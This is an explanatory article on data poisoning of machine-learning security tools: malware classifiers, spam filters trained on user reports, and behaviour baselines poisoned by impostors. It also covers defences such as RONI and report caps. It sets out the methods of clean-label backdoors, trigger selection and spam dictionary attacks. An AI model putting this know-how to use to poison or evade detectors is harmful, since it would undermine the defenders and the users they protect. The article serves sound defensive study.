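# Data Poisoning and AI-Driven Identity Attacks on Machine-Learning Security Systems

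## How security tools learn, and where attackers can reach them

Many programs that protect computers and accounts learn their rules from examples. These include spam filters, malware classifiers (which sort programs into harmful and harmless), network intrusion detectors and the face checks in banking apps. A training algorithm uses a set of past cases, called the training data, to derive a way of judging new ones. The data the finished tool reads to judge a case, such as a file, a log line, a sign-in or a video, is called detection data.

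Data poisoning means deliberately corrupting training data so that the resulting model errs as the attacker wishes. An identity attack means gaining access by posing as a legitimate user or account, for example with a stolen password or an AI-generated face, rather than by exploiting a software flaw. The two attacks require quite different skills, but they are connected because an impostor's activity ends up in the same records that security tools learn from.

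### One small detector

*EMBER* (Anderson and Roth, 2018) presents a public dataset of 1.1 million Windows programs, each described by its features, meaning properties that software can measure without running the program. One program in the set is 33,334 bytes long, imports 41 functions from Windows libraries, has no digital signature and contains 170 readable strings of text, none of them a web address. Code supplied with the dataset turns such features into a row of 2,351 numbers for each program. Most programs have a label, 0 for harmless or 1 for malicious.

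A training algorithm built 100 decision trees from 600,000 labelled programs. Each tree is a branching series of yes-or-no questions about the numbers that describe a program, and each new tree corrects errors that the earlier ones left. For a new program, the tool combines the trees' answers into a score between 0 and 1. Somebody has to choose a threshold above which the tool raises an alarm. Two rates describe the results of that choice.

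$$\text{true positive rate} = \frac{\text{malicious items flagged}}{\text{all malicious items}} \qquad \text{false positive rate} = \frac{\text{harmless items flagged}}{\text{all harmless items}}$$

With the threshold at 0.871, the model flagged about 93% of the malicious test programs and fewer than 0.1% of the harmless ones. With a looser threshold, it flagged 98.2% of the malicious programs and just under 1% of the harmless ones.

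On paper the looser setting looks like the better bargain, since it buys five points of detection for less than one point of false alarms. But suppose a scanner sees a million new files a day and one in a thousand is malicious. The looser setting then catches 982 of the 1,000 malicious files and raises up to 9,990 false alarms. At 0.871 the scanner catches 930 and raises at most 999. The extra 52 detections cost some 9,000 extra false alarms, every one of which blocks somebody's legitimate program or takes up an analyst's time. In general, if a share π of all items is malicious, the share of alarms that are real is

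$$\frac{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi}{\text{TPR}\cdot\pi+\text{FPR}\cdot(1-\pi)}$$

where TPR and FPR are the two rates above. In the example that comes to about 9% of alarms at the loose setting and 48% at the strict one. If only one file in 10,000 is malicious, even the strict setting drops to about 9%.

Stefan Axelsson made this argument about intrusion detection in 2000, calling it the base-rate fallacy. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, found that the field had not really taken it into account. Most learned detectors still raised about one false alarm per hundred harmless events, and only rare exceptions came near one per thousand. Laboratory results tend to hide the problem because test sets often contain as much malware as harmless software. *Dos and Don'ts of Machine Learning in Computer Security* (2020) makes this point and recommends judging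 false positives against the number of harmless items a tool will meet in practice. Attacks can be far rarer in practice than in such test sets. *AI-Driven Security Alert Screening and Alert Fatigue Mitigation in Security Operations Centers* (2026) cites one large operation where only about 0.01% of daily alerts were linked to a true attack.

A false positive rate of 0.1% is a rough working figure, and whether it is strict enough depends on volume. Microsoft screens 5 billion emails a day, according to its *Extortion and ransomware drive over half of cyberattacks* (2025). If nearly all were harmless, a rate of 0.1% would stop about 5 million good messages daily. A small operation can tolerate a much higher rate. *One Detector Fits All* (2025) describes a detector of malicious software packages running in two places. On PyPI, the public repository of Python packages, a false positive rate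 of 0.1% meant about two false alarms a day. A company checking only the packages it used could choose a setting that had produced 10% false positives in earlier tests, and it saw 1.24 false alarms a day.

### Following a file through the pipeline

Commercial detectors rarely consist of a single model. Vendors keep the details secret, but in *Windows Malware Detector as a Compound AI System*, Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2026) infer a common three-layer design from what companies have published. The first layer checks a file for signatures, byte patterns from known malware, which takes hundredths of a second. Next, an EMBER-style static model scores the file's structure. If that model is unsure, the file goes to a sandbox, an isolated machine that runs it for several seconds while another model scores its behaviour.

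All of these layers need data, and outsiders can insert their own most freely during collection. Anyone can send an email to a spam filter's users, and anyone who can reach a network can generate traffic on it. Malware researchers and vendors rely heavily on files that strangers submit. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), the successor to EMBER, uses files collected on the day someone first submitted them to VirusTotal, a service that runs about 70 antivirus products on whatever people upload. Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues (2025) point out in *Adversarial Machine Learning* that attackers can upload files to such platforms too.

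Labelling comes next. Joyce and colleagues called a file harmless if no antivirus product flagged it in a scan at least 30 days after its first submission, and malicious if five or more unrelated products did. They discarded the rest. An outsider may well have written the file, but only the antivirus results determine its label. Other tools take labels from users who report spam, so an attacker with an account can supply both the message and its label.

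Training normally happens on systems the vendor controls, so to reach the model or its code directly, an outsider must break in or supply a component the vendor uses. After deployment, outsiders can reach the tool through its input, because its purpose is to read what they produce.

Data that a deployed tool reads then feeds back into its training. Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues (2026), in *FDM*, describe this loop for endpoint protection, the security software on individual computers. A local scanner checks each incoming file against signatures. If nothing matches, a local model scores the file, and files that score above a threshold are sent to the vendor's cloud. There, software extracts fuller features and analysts examine the result. The vendor uses confirmed threats to create new signatures and update the model, then pushes both to every protected device. A file that an attacker plants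 on one customer's machine can therefore slightly influence the model that protects all the others.

Filtering training data inside the pipeline gives attackers a less obvious way in. To save computing time, a designer may use the static model's scores to choose training data for the behaviour model. Files below a lower cutoff are treated as harmless, files above an upper cutoff as malicious, and only those in between go forward. Ponte and colleagues note that attackers may try to keep their files below the lower cutoff. Those files are then not run in the sandbox or used to train the behaviour model. In their experiments, the filtered pipeline needed less computation but had a wider attack surface and was less resistant to manipulated files.

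### Why vendors cannot simply stop retraining

Freezing a good model would close most of these entry points, but the model would become outdated as new threats appear. Vhito and colleagues cite a count by the testing institute AV-TEST of more than 30 million new malware strains and potentially unwanted programs in the first half of 2026.

*Dynamic Reasoning in Next-Gen Detection and Response* (2026) measures how a model ages on BODMAS, a public malware dataset, with a threshold set on the training data for a 0.1% false positive rate. One copy of the model was left unchanged and another was retrained monthly. By September 2020, the unchanged copy missed 3.8% of malware and the retrained copy missed 0.5%. The unchanged copy's false positive rate also varied, reaching 0.62% in February 2020, about six times the target. That month, the retrained copy had a false positive rate of 0.03%, but it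 detected only 95.9% of malware, compared with 98.6% for the unchanged copy.

Harmless software also changes, and this can be more damaging. In another test from the same paper, a model that chose which files to send to a sandbox sent 0.09% of harmless files built with familiar tools, but 29.9% of those built with a set of tools absent from the training data.

How often a vendor must retrain is less clear. Joyce and colleagues tested their model on files from the twelve weeks after its training data ended and found that the delay did little harm. The model did worse on 75 malware families (groups of related programs) that were new to it, scoring 0.90 on a combined measure of precision and detection, compared with 0.997 on the full test set. Part of that gap probably comes from the mix of files, since malware made up under 1% of the new-family test and half of the full one. Still, vendors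 seem able to wait weeks before retraining, though not years.

Each round of retraining needs recent data, which is the data outsiders have most recently been able to influence. *Backdoor Attacks During Retraining of Machine Learning Models* (Yudin, Reddy and colleagues, 2024) describes how a common way of choosing this data can help attackers. Defenders often pick samples that look unlike the old training data. Samples that an attacker has altered to evade the detector also look unlike it, so this method can add them to the next training set. Vassilev and colleagues list known attempts against Gmail's spam filter and against malware classification on VirusTotal, and in both cases the attackers counted on a model that kept updating itself.

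### Poisoning, evasion and their varieties

Vassilev and colleagues wrote the current taxonomy of attacks on machine learning for the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), published as AI 100-2 E2025. It sorts attacks by the stage of learning at which they occur, the attacker's goal, and what the attacker controls and knows.

Poisoning happens before a model finishes training, while evasion happens afterwards. Poisoning changes the model for everyone who uses it until somebody retrains it on clean data. In evasion, the attacker changes an input so that the model misjudges it. The model stays the same, so the attacker has to disguise every new item. These disguises can be simple. In one study that Vassilev and colleagues report, researchers went through 4,600 web pages about which a commercial phishing detector had been unsure and found 100 that attackers had doctored,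 using methods such as cropping, masking or blurring images.

Poisoning attacks have different goals. An availability attack makes the model perform worse overall, perhaps until its owner switches it off. It is comparatively easy to notice because standard accuracy measures fall. A targeted attack makes the model misjudge one chosen input, such as a particular piece of malware, without affecting its other judgments, so those measures barely change.

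A backdoor is a hidden rule that makes a model give the attacker's chosen answer for any input with a certain pattern of feature values, called the trigger. In the first published backdoor, from 2017, the attacker added a small patch to some of the training images and changed their labels. The trained model then put any picture with the patch into the attacker's chosen class. The attacker must plant the trigger in the training data and later add it to the item they want to get past the model. Malware authors can do the second step because they control their own files.

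Attacks also differ in whether the attacker controls the labels. In label flipping, the attacker gives training samples the wrong label. This is simple and requires no knowledge of the model, but wrecking a model this way may take a large share of poisoned samples. When antivirus products or analysts assign the labels, the attacker has to work with correct ones, which is called clean-label poisoning. For example, an attacker might submit many harmless programs that share an unusual combination of feature values. The labellers correctly mark them harmless, and the training algorithm learns that the combination predicts harmlessness. The model then gives malware with the same combination a lower maliciousness score. Checking the labels would not expose this attack, because they are all correct.

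The taxonomy also classifies attackers by how much they know. A white-box attacker knows the training data, the model and its settings. A black-box attacker knows little or nothing about the system and can at most send it queries. Gray-box attackers fall in between. Researchers often assume a white-box attacker to study the worst case, so a high success rate under that assumption is weak evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do.

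### The attacker's problem as a formula

Researchers usually state poisoning as two optimisation problems, one inside the other. The loss L is a number that grows as a model's scores move away from the correct labels, and θ stands for the model's adjustable parameters (in EMBER's case, the questions in the trees and the weight of each answer). The attacker picks the poisoned samples, written D with the subscript "poison":

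$$\max_{D_{\text{poison}}}\; L\big(D_{\text{test}},\,\theta^{*}\big) \qquad \text{subject to} \qquad \theta^{*}=\arg\min_{\theta}\; L\big(D_{\text{clean}}\cup D_{\text{poison}},\,\theta\big)$$

In the right-hand part, the defender trains the model as usual, finding the parameters θ* that give the smallest loss on all the training data, clean and poisoned. In the left-hand part, the attacker searches for the poison that makes the trained model perform as badly as possible on test data, the cases it will evaluate later. The attack relies on the defender training correctly and fitting the poisoned data along with the clean data.

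The formula as written describes an availability attack. For a targeted attack, the test data are only the one input that the attacker wants the model to get wrong. For a backdoor, they are malicious items carrying the trigger, and the attacker usually also needs the model to keep working on everything else so that nobody grows suspicious. In clean-label poisoning, the attacker also cannot choose the labels. Every version limits the amount of poison, which is usually measured by the poisoning rate, the share of the training set that the attacker has altered or added. If the training set has 600,000 clean programs, a rate of 1% requires about 6,000 poisoned ones.

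Solving this exactly is rarely practical, because the attacker must train a model to see the effect of each candidate set of poison. Anderson and Roth's model took three hours to train on a 2015 laptop, so trying a thousand candidates one after another would take 125 days. Attackers in the literature take shortcuts. Some craft the poison against a substitute model of their own, and it often works against the real one too. Others skip the optimisation and use a rule of thumb such as label flipping.

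### Identity attacks

An impostor needs none of this. Most identity attacks are crude. More than 97% of those in Microsoft's 2025 figures were password attacks, according to The Record's *Microsoft warns of a 32% surge in identity hacks*. The intruder guesses a password, buys it or tricks someone into revealing it, and then signs in as that user.

Infosecurity Magazine's *AI Attacks Surge as Microsoft Process 100 Trillion Signals Daily* reports Microsoft's finding that attackers use generative AI to automate phishing and to scale up social engineering, the manipulation of people into giving access. In its Digital Defense Report a year later, Microsoft (2026) adds that AI lowers the cost of sophisticated methods and that people find synthetic content harder to tell from the real thing. The report also counts the accounts of applications and AI agents as identities, which attackers can take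 over too. The 97% figure is a reason for some caution about how much AI contributes to these attacks, since large-scale password guessing is much older than generative AI.

Fraudsters were attacking face checks before the current tools existed. In the second half of 2020, the identity service ID.me, which several US states used to check benefit claimants, found more than 80,000 attempts to fool its checks with masks, deepfakes (AI-made or AI-altered images and video) or pictures of other people. Vassilev and colleagues count these as evasion because the fraudsters changed the input to a model that was already trained.

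Impostors are harder to detect than malware because their features reveal less. A malicious program has to contain the code that does the harm, and more than two thousand measurements per file usually capture some sign of it. A sign-in record contains only an account name, a time, a rough location and a device. An intruder with the right password and a plausible location produces nearly the same values as the account's owner. A detector scores sign-ins by their features alone, so two sign-ins with identical features get the same score, and any threshold that stops the intruder also stops the owner. An impostor with a plausible face creates the same problem for a video check. Adding features helps if the intruder cannot copy them, and sign-in scoring is largely a search for such features.

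A successful impostor also damages the data other tools depend on, starting with detection data. Once an intruder is in, the logs show every action as the legitimate user's, so each tool that reads those logs works from a false record of who did what.

The other kind of damage is to training data, and it happens through retraining. Behaviour monitors compare each user with a baseline, a learned picture of what is normal for that user, and they commonly refresh it from activity that raised no alarm. A hypothetical monitor averages an employee's daily uploads over the last 100 days, refreshes the average every ten days, and raises an alarm at three times the average. The employee uploads 10 megabytes a day, so the limit is 30. An intruder using the account raises the daily total to 29 megabytes for ten days without triggering an alarm. The refreshed average is 11.9 megabytes, so the limit rises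 to 35.7. Another ten days at 35 megabytes push the limit past 43. The intruder has poisoned the baseline by passing for the employee, without touching the training system. Yudin and colleagues worked with network traffic and Android malware, so their results do not show how often this happens with stolen accounts, but the route into the training data is the same.

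## Spam filters trained on users' reports

Outsiders can supply a spam filter with both training messages and labels. Researchers showed in 2008 how much damage a sender could do with messages alone. Within three years, webmail services described spammers attacking the labels.

### From word counts to a verdict

SpamBayes, a free filter that users had downloaded more than 700,000 times by 2008, splits each email into tokens, which are mostly words. It counts how many spam messages and how many legitimate ones contain each word w, and computes a raw spam score from the counts:

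$$P_S(w)=\frac{N_S(w)/N_S}{N_S(w)/N_S+N_H(w)/N_H}$$

N_S is the number of spam messages in the training data, and N_S(w) is the number of those that contain the word w. N_H and N_H(w) are the same counts for legitimate mail, or "ham". Suppose a building firm trains its filter on 500 spam and 500 legitimate messages, and "scaffolding" occurs in one spam message and five legitimate ones. The word's raw score is 1/6, or about 0.17.

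Six messages are thin evidence, so SpamBayes pulls the raw score towards a starting value x. The pull has a fixed strength s, and it matters less as N(w), the number of training messages containing the word, grows:

$$f(w)=\frac{s\,x+N(w)\,P_S(w)}{s+N(w)}$$

With x at 0.5 and s at 1, "scaffolding" gets 0.21. To judge a new message, SpamBayes takes up to 150 of its words, those with scores furthest from 0.5, and combines them:

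$$I=\frac{1+H-S}{2}$$

H is the probability that the same number of random values between 0 and 1 would have a product no larger than that of the word scores. It approaches 1 when the words look like spam. S is the same quantity computed from 1 − f(w), and it approaches 1 when the words look legitimate. By default, SpamBayes labels a message scoring up to 0.15 as legitimate, one scoring above 0.9 as spam, and anything in between as "unsure".

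Now an attacker sends the firm ten junk messages, each containing "scaffolding" and four other words that had the same counts in the training data. The recipients correctly mark the messages as spam. Each word now appears in 11 of 510 spam messages and 5 of 500 legitimate ones. The table shows the effect on a legitimate message whose only informative words are these five.

| Poisoned messages added | Score of each word | Score of the message | Verdict |
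|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.21 | 0.06 | legitimate |
| 10 | 0.67 | 0.80 | unsure |
| 20 | 0.79 | 0.94 | spam |

Ten messages are only 1% of the training set, but they are ten of the eleven spam messages that contain the word. The same ten messages would move a word that already occurred in 100 spam and 200 legitimate messages only from 0.33 to 0.35. Most words are rare in any one mailbox, though, and for a rare word a few poisoned messages outweigh all the genuine ones.

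### Dictionary and focused attacks

In *Exploiting Machine Learning to Subvert Your Spam Filter*, Nelson, Barreno and colleagues (2008) tested data poisoning on SpamBayes using real email. They assumed an organisation that trains one filter on everyone's email and retrains it periodically, perhaps weekly. The attacker can write the body of an email but not its headers, and every poisoned message enters the training data as spam. The messages really are spam, so their labels are correct and the attack is clean-label.

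The dictionary attack is an availability attack in which each poisoned message contains a huge list of words. Retraining on these messages raises the spam scores of nearly all the listed words. Once enough legitimate mail disappears, users switch the filter off or search their spam folders, and either way they see the spammer's advertisements. Nelson and colleagues used training sets of 10,000 messages, half of them spam. When 101 poisoned messages, about 1% of the total, each listed the 90,000 most frequent words in online discussion groups, the filter misclassified 36% of legitimate mail. An ordinary English dictionary of 98,568 words did less harm because it lacked slang and common misspellings.

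The 1% figure makes the attack look somewhat easier than it is. SpamBayes counts the messages that contain a word and ignores their length, so one very long message can distort the scores of 90,000 words at once. Nelson and colleagues acknowledge that when poisoned messages made up 2% of the mail, they contained about 6.4 times as many tokens as all the original messages. Each was therefore about 300 times as long as an average message, and a simple size limit would stop it. To include each word as often as the 1% attack did, but in messages of normal length, an attacker would need more than 30,000 messages, three times as many as the original mailbox held. An attacker who knows something about the victim's vocabulary can use a shorter word list.

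The focused attack targets one expected email. Nelson and colleagues give the example of a contractor who wants to stop a client from seeing a competitor's bid. The contractor sends the client spam containing words the bid will probably use, such as the names of the competing company, its products and its staff. In the experiment, the researchers put 300 poisoned messages into a mailbox of 5,000, and each attack targeted one of 20 randomly chosen legitimate emails. Guessing 30% of the target's words changed the filter's classification of 60% of the targets. With 100 poisoned messages and half the words guessed, the filter misclassified the target 32% of the time.

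Partial guesses work because each guessed word's spam score rises sharply. The score of a missed word falls slightly, but not enough to offset that rise. It falls because the total number of spam messages has grown, so the word now occurs in a smaller share of them. The exact percentages are rough because there were only twenty targets.

### Testing each message before training on it

Nelson and colleagues' main defence, Reject On Negative Impact (RONI), measures what each new message would do to a filter and discards the harmful ones. For every candidate message, the defender

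1. draws 20 training messages and 50 validation messages at random from mail already in the training pool;
2. trains one filter on the 20 messages and another on the 20 plus the candidate;
3. runs both filters on the validation messages and counts how many more mistakes the second one makes;
4. repeats this with five different draws and averages the results;
5. keeps the candidate out of the training data if it caused a large enough loss of accuracy.

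The tiny training set helps because one message among 21 can shift many verdicts, while the effect of one among 10,000 is too small to measure. Each dictionary message reduced the number of correctly classified legitimate messages by at least 6.8 on average, while no ordinary spam message reduced it by more than 4.4. A cut-off between those values caught all the attack messages in the test and none of the 120 ordinary spam messages. When a contributor to the SpamBayes mailing list suggested implementing the scheme, Van Gasse (2008) replied in *interesting paper* that people training a filter by hand already did something like it intuitively.

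RONI needs up to ten small training runs and 500 classifications to test each candidate, so a pool of 10,000 candidates needs up to 100,000 training runs. In a larger test two years later, the same group found that RONI made training about a hundred times slower, though they had not optimised the code. It also threw out about 3% of the mail that was not part of an attack. The filter trained on the remaining mail recognised 95% of legitimate mail instead of 97%, but caught 87% of spam instead of 80%. The group also worried that RONI might reject the first examples of a new kind of spam, because these can look unlike the spam already in the pool.

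RONI did poorly against focused attacks. It can detect damage only to messages like those in the validation set, and the competitor's bid has not arrived yet. Even when the attacker knew every word of the target, the later test removed only a quarter of the poisoned messages.

Nelson and colleagues also tried leaving the attack messages in the training data and adjusting the filter's thresholds. A dictionary attack raises the scores of spam and legitimate mail together, so new thresholds might still separate them. The adjusted filter never classified legitimate mail as spam, but it marked almost all spam as unsure, even when attack messages made up only 1% of the training data. The later *A Mixture Model Based Defense for Data Poisoning Attacks* (2018) splits spam into two statistical groups so that the attack messages gather in one and barely affect the other.

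### Spammers who vote

The 2008 experiments deliberately excluded attackers who can get poisoned messages labelled legitimate. Nelson and colleagues noted that such labels could allow stronger attacks that put spam into the inbox. Webmail services let users apply this label with the "not spam" button, which is meant for recovering good mail from the spam folder.

Scarrow (2010), in *Using All the Tools at Our Disposal to Stop Spam Scams*, announced a Microsoft lawsuit over an attack on these labels, alleging that a group of spammers had opened millions of Hotmail accounts and hired people to mark their spam as legitimate by hand. Ramachandran, Dasgupta and colleagues (2011), in *Spam or ham?*, described an automated version at a large webmail provider. Spammers used bots to make compromised accounts vote "not spam" on incoming spam, which let the sending addresses stay in use for longer.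 Using four months of votes, the researchers grouped accounts by their voting behaviour and identified 1.1 million as potentially compromised, with a false positive rate of 0.17%. That rate would wrongly implicate 170,000 of every 100 million honest accounts examined, so the count is approximate, but it still suggests that spammers were casting false votes on a large scale by then.

In both cases the poisoning started with an identity attack, because the votes came from fake or stolen accounts.

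In the best-known public account, *Attacks against machine learning*, a survey drawing on Google's anti-abuse work, Bursztein (2018) wrote that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly tried to mislead Gmail's filter by reporting massive amounts of spam as not spam. There were at least four large attempts between the end of November 2017 and early 2018.

Bursztein calls these campaigns attempts to skew the classifier and does not claim that any of them succeeded. He does not report how many accounts or reports were involved, how far the classifier moved, or how much extra spam reached inboxes. The repeated attempts are good evidence that attackers thought the effort worthwhile, but there is little evidence about whether they did much damage. Google could also count only the campaigns it recognised, so the four might not include a gradual one that resembled normal user behaviour.

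### Limiting what a false report can do

Bursztein recommends three defences against such campaigns as general advice to people who build these systems. The survey does not explain how Gmail applies each one.

The first is to stop any small group of users or internet addresses from supplying a large part of the training data, for example by capping each user's reports or giving each further report from the same user less weight. Suppose a million honest users each report one message, and a spammer with 1,000 accounts reports 500 from each. The spammer supplies a third of all reports. With a cap of five per account, that share falls to 0.5%, and the spammer needs 100,000 accounts to get back to a third. That is expensive but possible, as the figures from Hotmail and from Ramachandran and colleagues show. Bursztein observes that such limits are a major reason black markets for accounts exist.

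Another defence is to compare each newly trained classifier with the previous one before relying on it. In a "dark launch", the new model classifies live mail alongside the old one, but its output has no effect. If the results differ for a large class of messages, engineers can look for the cause. Comparing the new model with only the previous version would probably miss poisoning that shifts the model a little in each round of training, as the intruder in the upload example shifted the alarm limit.

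Finally, the provider can keep a "golden dataset", a curated set of attacks and normal messages that every new model must classify correctly before release. This resembles RONI, but it tests the whole model once per release instead of testing every message, so it takes far less computation. A failed test shows that something is wrong but does not identify the reports responsible. Like RONI, it also misses attacks on messages unlike any in the set.

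### How much of this applies to current filters

The 2008 dictionary attack would probably do little against a large provider today. According to Bursztein, Gmail already combined a sender reputation system, a large linear classifier and a deep learning classifier by 2018. Kumaran (2022), in *Understanding Gmail's spam filters*, lists the sender's internet address, domain and authentication among the signals. TechSpot's *Gmail wants to win the war on junk mail* describes a newer component that compares words by their visual similarity, which helps against disguised spellings. Google credits it with a 38% improvement in spam detection and nearly 20% fewer false positives. In December 2024, Google's *Email scams surge over the holiday* reported that a language model trained on phishing, malware and spam blocked 20% more spam than before and reviewed 1,000 times more user-reported spam each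 day. None of these figures measures resistance to poisoning. An organisation that runs its own word-count filter and retrains it on all incoming mail is still exposed to roughly the attack that Nelson and colleagues described.

Poisoning through user feedback is less outdated. Kumaran calls this feedback "key" to Gmail's filtering and confirms that the filters learn from users' actions. A better text model may make false reports easier to spot by comparing each report with the message, but there is no public information on whether this happens in practice. Bursztein's 2018 account still appears to be the most recent detailed one from a major provider of campaigns to pass off spam as legitimate.

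Google's more recent disclosures concern reports in the other direction, which can hurt legitimate senders. Bursztein calls the malicious use of such reports "feedback weaponization" and advises providers never to link feedback directly to a penalty without checking that the feedback is authentic. According to Google's *Gmail Program Policies*, each time users mark a sender's mail as spam, that sender's future messages become more likely to land in the spam folder. As of October 2026, Google's *Email sender guidelines* also required senders to keep their user-reported spam rate below 0.3%.

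On 8 September, Gmail opened a scheme that gives special treatment to mail from verified US political committees (Campbell, 2026, *Gmail verification program lets political campaigns escape its spam filter*). Committees must stay under the same 0.3% limit, measured over 14 days (Greenwood, 2026, *Google to Let Political Campaigns Bypass Gmail's Spam Filters*). Mailgun, an email delivery company, points out that Google has not explained exactly how the filter handles participating mail. In a 2022 pilot, such messages skipped some of the normal spam detection, and Gmail relied more directly on user feedback.

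If Gmail counted every report equally, a committee that delivered 20,000 messages in 14 days would reach the limit with 60 reports. Sixty opponents could join its mailing list and each report one message. There is no public evidence that anyone has done this, and Google may well discount reports from suspicious accounts. But recipients also have honest reasons to complain. In 2025, the chairman of the US Federal Trade Commission demanded that Google explain why Gmail was blocking Republican senders, after media reports about messages from the fundraising platform WinRed. Experts who track spam volumes told Krebs on Security (2025) that WinRed's mailing methods had become much more like spam than those of its Democratic counterpart. A burst of complaints could therefore come from a hostile campaign or from people tired of the emails, and the reports would look the same in either case.

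## Backdoors in Windows malware classifiers

Malware classifiers learn mostly from programs that antivirus products have labelled, so an attacker usually has to poison the training data with correctly labelled files. The best-studied method is a clean-label backdoor.

### From program file to score

A Windows program file begins with headers, which specify what kind of machine the program needs, where its code starts and how the operating system should lay the program out in memory. The sections that follow hold contents such as code, data and icons. EMBER's software takes eight groups of measurements from the file: general properties such as file size, the headers, the sections, the functions the program imports from Windows libraries, the functions it makes available to other programs, its readable text, and two summaries of its byte values.

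Some of these are already numbers. Others are names, and a program can contain any number of them. Anderson and Roth handle the names with feature hashing, which uses a fixed formula to assign each imported function's name to one of 1,024 counters, so the row of numbers has the same length for every program. Unrelated names can share a counter, and the counter alone doesn't show which names raised it.

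Each of the model's 100 trees then leads the row of numbers to one end point, which carries a positive or negative amount. The model adds up the amounts and converts the sum to a score between 0 and 1:

$$F(x)=\sum_{t=1}^{100} f_t(x) \qquad \text{score}=\frac{1}{1+e^{-F(x)}}$$

The strict threshold of 0.871 corresponds to a sum of about 1.9. Malware that scores 0.99 has a sum of about 4.6, so an attacker who wants it to pass must offset the difference of 2.7 with evidence that the file is harmless, which a backdoor supplies artificially.

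The first EMBER dataset has 300,000 harmless, 300,000 malicious and 300,000 unlabelled programs for training, plus 200,000 for testing. Anderson and Roth labelled a program malicious only if more than 40 antivirus products flagged it and harmless only if none did, and they call the result "relatively 'easy'". EMBER2024 covers 3.2 million files in six formats, including Android apps and PDFs, and describes each with up to 2,568 numbers. Joyce and colleagues also set aside 6,315 malicious files that every antivirus product had missed at first. The datasets' difference in age matters when interpreting older experiments. *Building an Adversarial Malware Dataset by Family and Type* (Košťál and Jureček, 2026) reports that, on one collection of 44,607 real malware files, a model trained on EMBER's 2018 edition detected 42.1% and the EMBER2024 model detected 97.6%.

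### Why vendors train on strangers' files

Severi, Meyer and colleagues (2020) estimate in *Explanation-Guided Backdoor Poisoning Attacks Against Malware Classifiers* that a commercial classifier needs tens to hundreds of millions of labelled programs to perform well enough. Harmless programs are the difficult ones to collect because they include software that companies wrote for their own use, many versions of every popular product, and the output of many different compilers. Copyright also often prevents people from sharing harmless programs, while malware circulates freely among researchers.

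Large vendors collect files from their customers' machines, exchange them with one another, and buy labelled files from platforms such as VirusTotal. They cannot check all these files by hand. *Gray-Box Poisoning of Continuous Malware Ingestion Pipelines* (Dolejš, Jureček and Lórencz, 2026) cites an estimate of 560,000 new malware samples a day. Vendors also want harmless programs, which helps clean-label attackers because the files they use as poison are harmless programs.

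### Choosing a trigger

Severi and colleagues start by estimating which features sway the model. They use SHAP, a method that divides the credit for a model's output among its inputs. Suppose a model's sum stands at 0 before it has seen any feature of a file. Learning only that the file has no digital signature adds 1. Learning only that it contains compressed code adds 2. Learning both adds 5, because the combination is more suspicious than either fact alone. If the signature comes first, it gets credit for 1 point and the compression for 4. In the opposite order, the compression gets 2 and the signature 3. SHAP averages over the possible orders, which gives the missing signature 2 points and the compression 3. With many features, the credits φ still add up to the model's sum for that file:

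$$F(x)=\phi_0+\sum_{j}\phi_j(x)$$

Here φ₀ is the starting value. A positive φ pushes the classification towards "malicious" and a negative one towards "harmless". Adding up a feature's φ values over many files shows which way it usually pushes, and adding up their absolute values shows how much it matters overall.

The attacker picks a few influential features and a value for each, and these values together form the trigger. Severi and colleagues tried several ways of choosing the values. Rare values give the attacker strong control because few other training files contain them, so little evidence contradicts the poison, but they also make the poisoned files look unusual. A more cautious attacker chooses values that often occur together in harmless programs. This trigger is harder to notice, but the poison has to outweigh what the model learns about those values from other training files.

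The attacker then gives these values to harmless programs, submits them and waits for the vendor to retrain. The new trees contain branches that lower the score of any program with this combination of values, including malware.

In the most favourable experiment, the attacker knew the model and the training data and could set any of the 2,351 features. Severi and colleagues put an eight-feature trigger into 6,000 harmless programs, 1% of the training set. The retrained tree model detected less than 3% of the trigger-carrying malware that the clean model had caught. With 1,500 poisoned programs, it detected less than half. Accuracy on ordinary files changed by less than 0.1% on average, so the usual tests would not have revealed the backdoor. A neural network trained on the same data needed a larger trigger. It detected about 5% of the triggered malware with a 32-feature trigger and under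 1% with a 128-feature trigger.

These numbers come from an old and easy dataset. Utomo, Okamoto and colleagues (2026) repeated this kind of attack at a 1% poisoning rate in *Trigger Value Selection in Clean-Label Malware Backdoors*. Two of the original triggers succeeded 70 to 78% of the time on EMBER's 2018 edition but only about 15% of the time on EMBER2024. Putting the poison into harmless files that already resembled malware raised success on EMBER2024 to 99%.

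### From numbers back to a working program

For legal reasons, the EMBER datasets contain measurements of programs, not the programs themselves. An experimenter can therefore simulate poisoning by overwriting a number in a table. A real attacker needs a working program that produces that number when the vendor measures it. Researchers call the table of numbers the feature space and the files the problem space.

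To find features an attacker could control, Severi and colleagues first excluded all the hashed ones, because it is very hard to work out what change to a file would produce a given count. That left 35 of the 2,351 features, many of which depend on one another. For instance, adding a writable section to a program also raises its total section count, so an attacker cannot set the two numbers independently. Removing such conflicts left 17 features. An attacker cannot set even these to any value, because a file can easily grow but cannot shrink to a chosen size without losing something it needs.

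The researchers then tried to alter 100 harmless and 100 malicious programs for each of two models and ran the altered programs in a sandbox. Some alterations failed, usually because the file was already larger than the trigger required. All the successfully altered harmless programs kept their harmless label, but only 61 to 66% of the altered malware still did its damage. An attacker could use up to 75% of the harmless files and 47% of the malicious ones. That is enough for an attack, because the attacker can choose which files to use, and someone writing new malware can design it around the trigger.

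The table shows how the attack on the tree model weakened as Severi and colleagues took away the attacker's advantages. The last column counts only malware that the clean model had caught, and the poisoning rate is 1% throughout.

| What the attacker knows | Features in the trigger | Triggered malware still detected |
|---|---|---|
| The model and all the training data | 8, chosen from all 2,351 | under 3% |
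| A substitute model | 16, chosen from all 2,351 | about 18% |
| The real model's scores, but not its workings | chosen from the 17 editable ones | 45% |
| A substitute model | chosen from the 17 editable ones | 55% |
| A substitute model and a fifth of the training data; the trigger blends in | chosen from the 17 editable ones | about 89% |

The attacker in the bottom row is the closest to an ordinary outsider who wants the poison to go unnoticed, and achieves little at a 1% poisoning rate. At 4%, detection falls to about 60%. Even this attacker knows which features the vendor measures. Severi and colleagues acknowledge this assumption as a limitation, but defend it partly by arguing that the structure of a program file suggests natural features to measure. The attack also worked on other file formats. When triggers were limited to editable features, a PDF classifier detected 21% of triggered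 malware at a 1.5% poisoning rate, and an Android classifier detected 43% at 2%.

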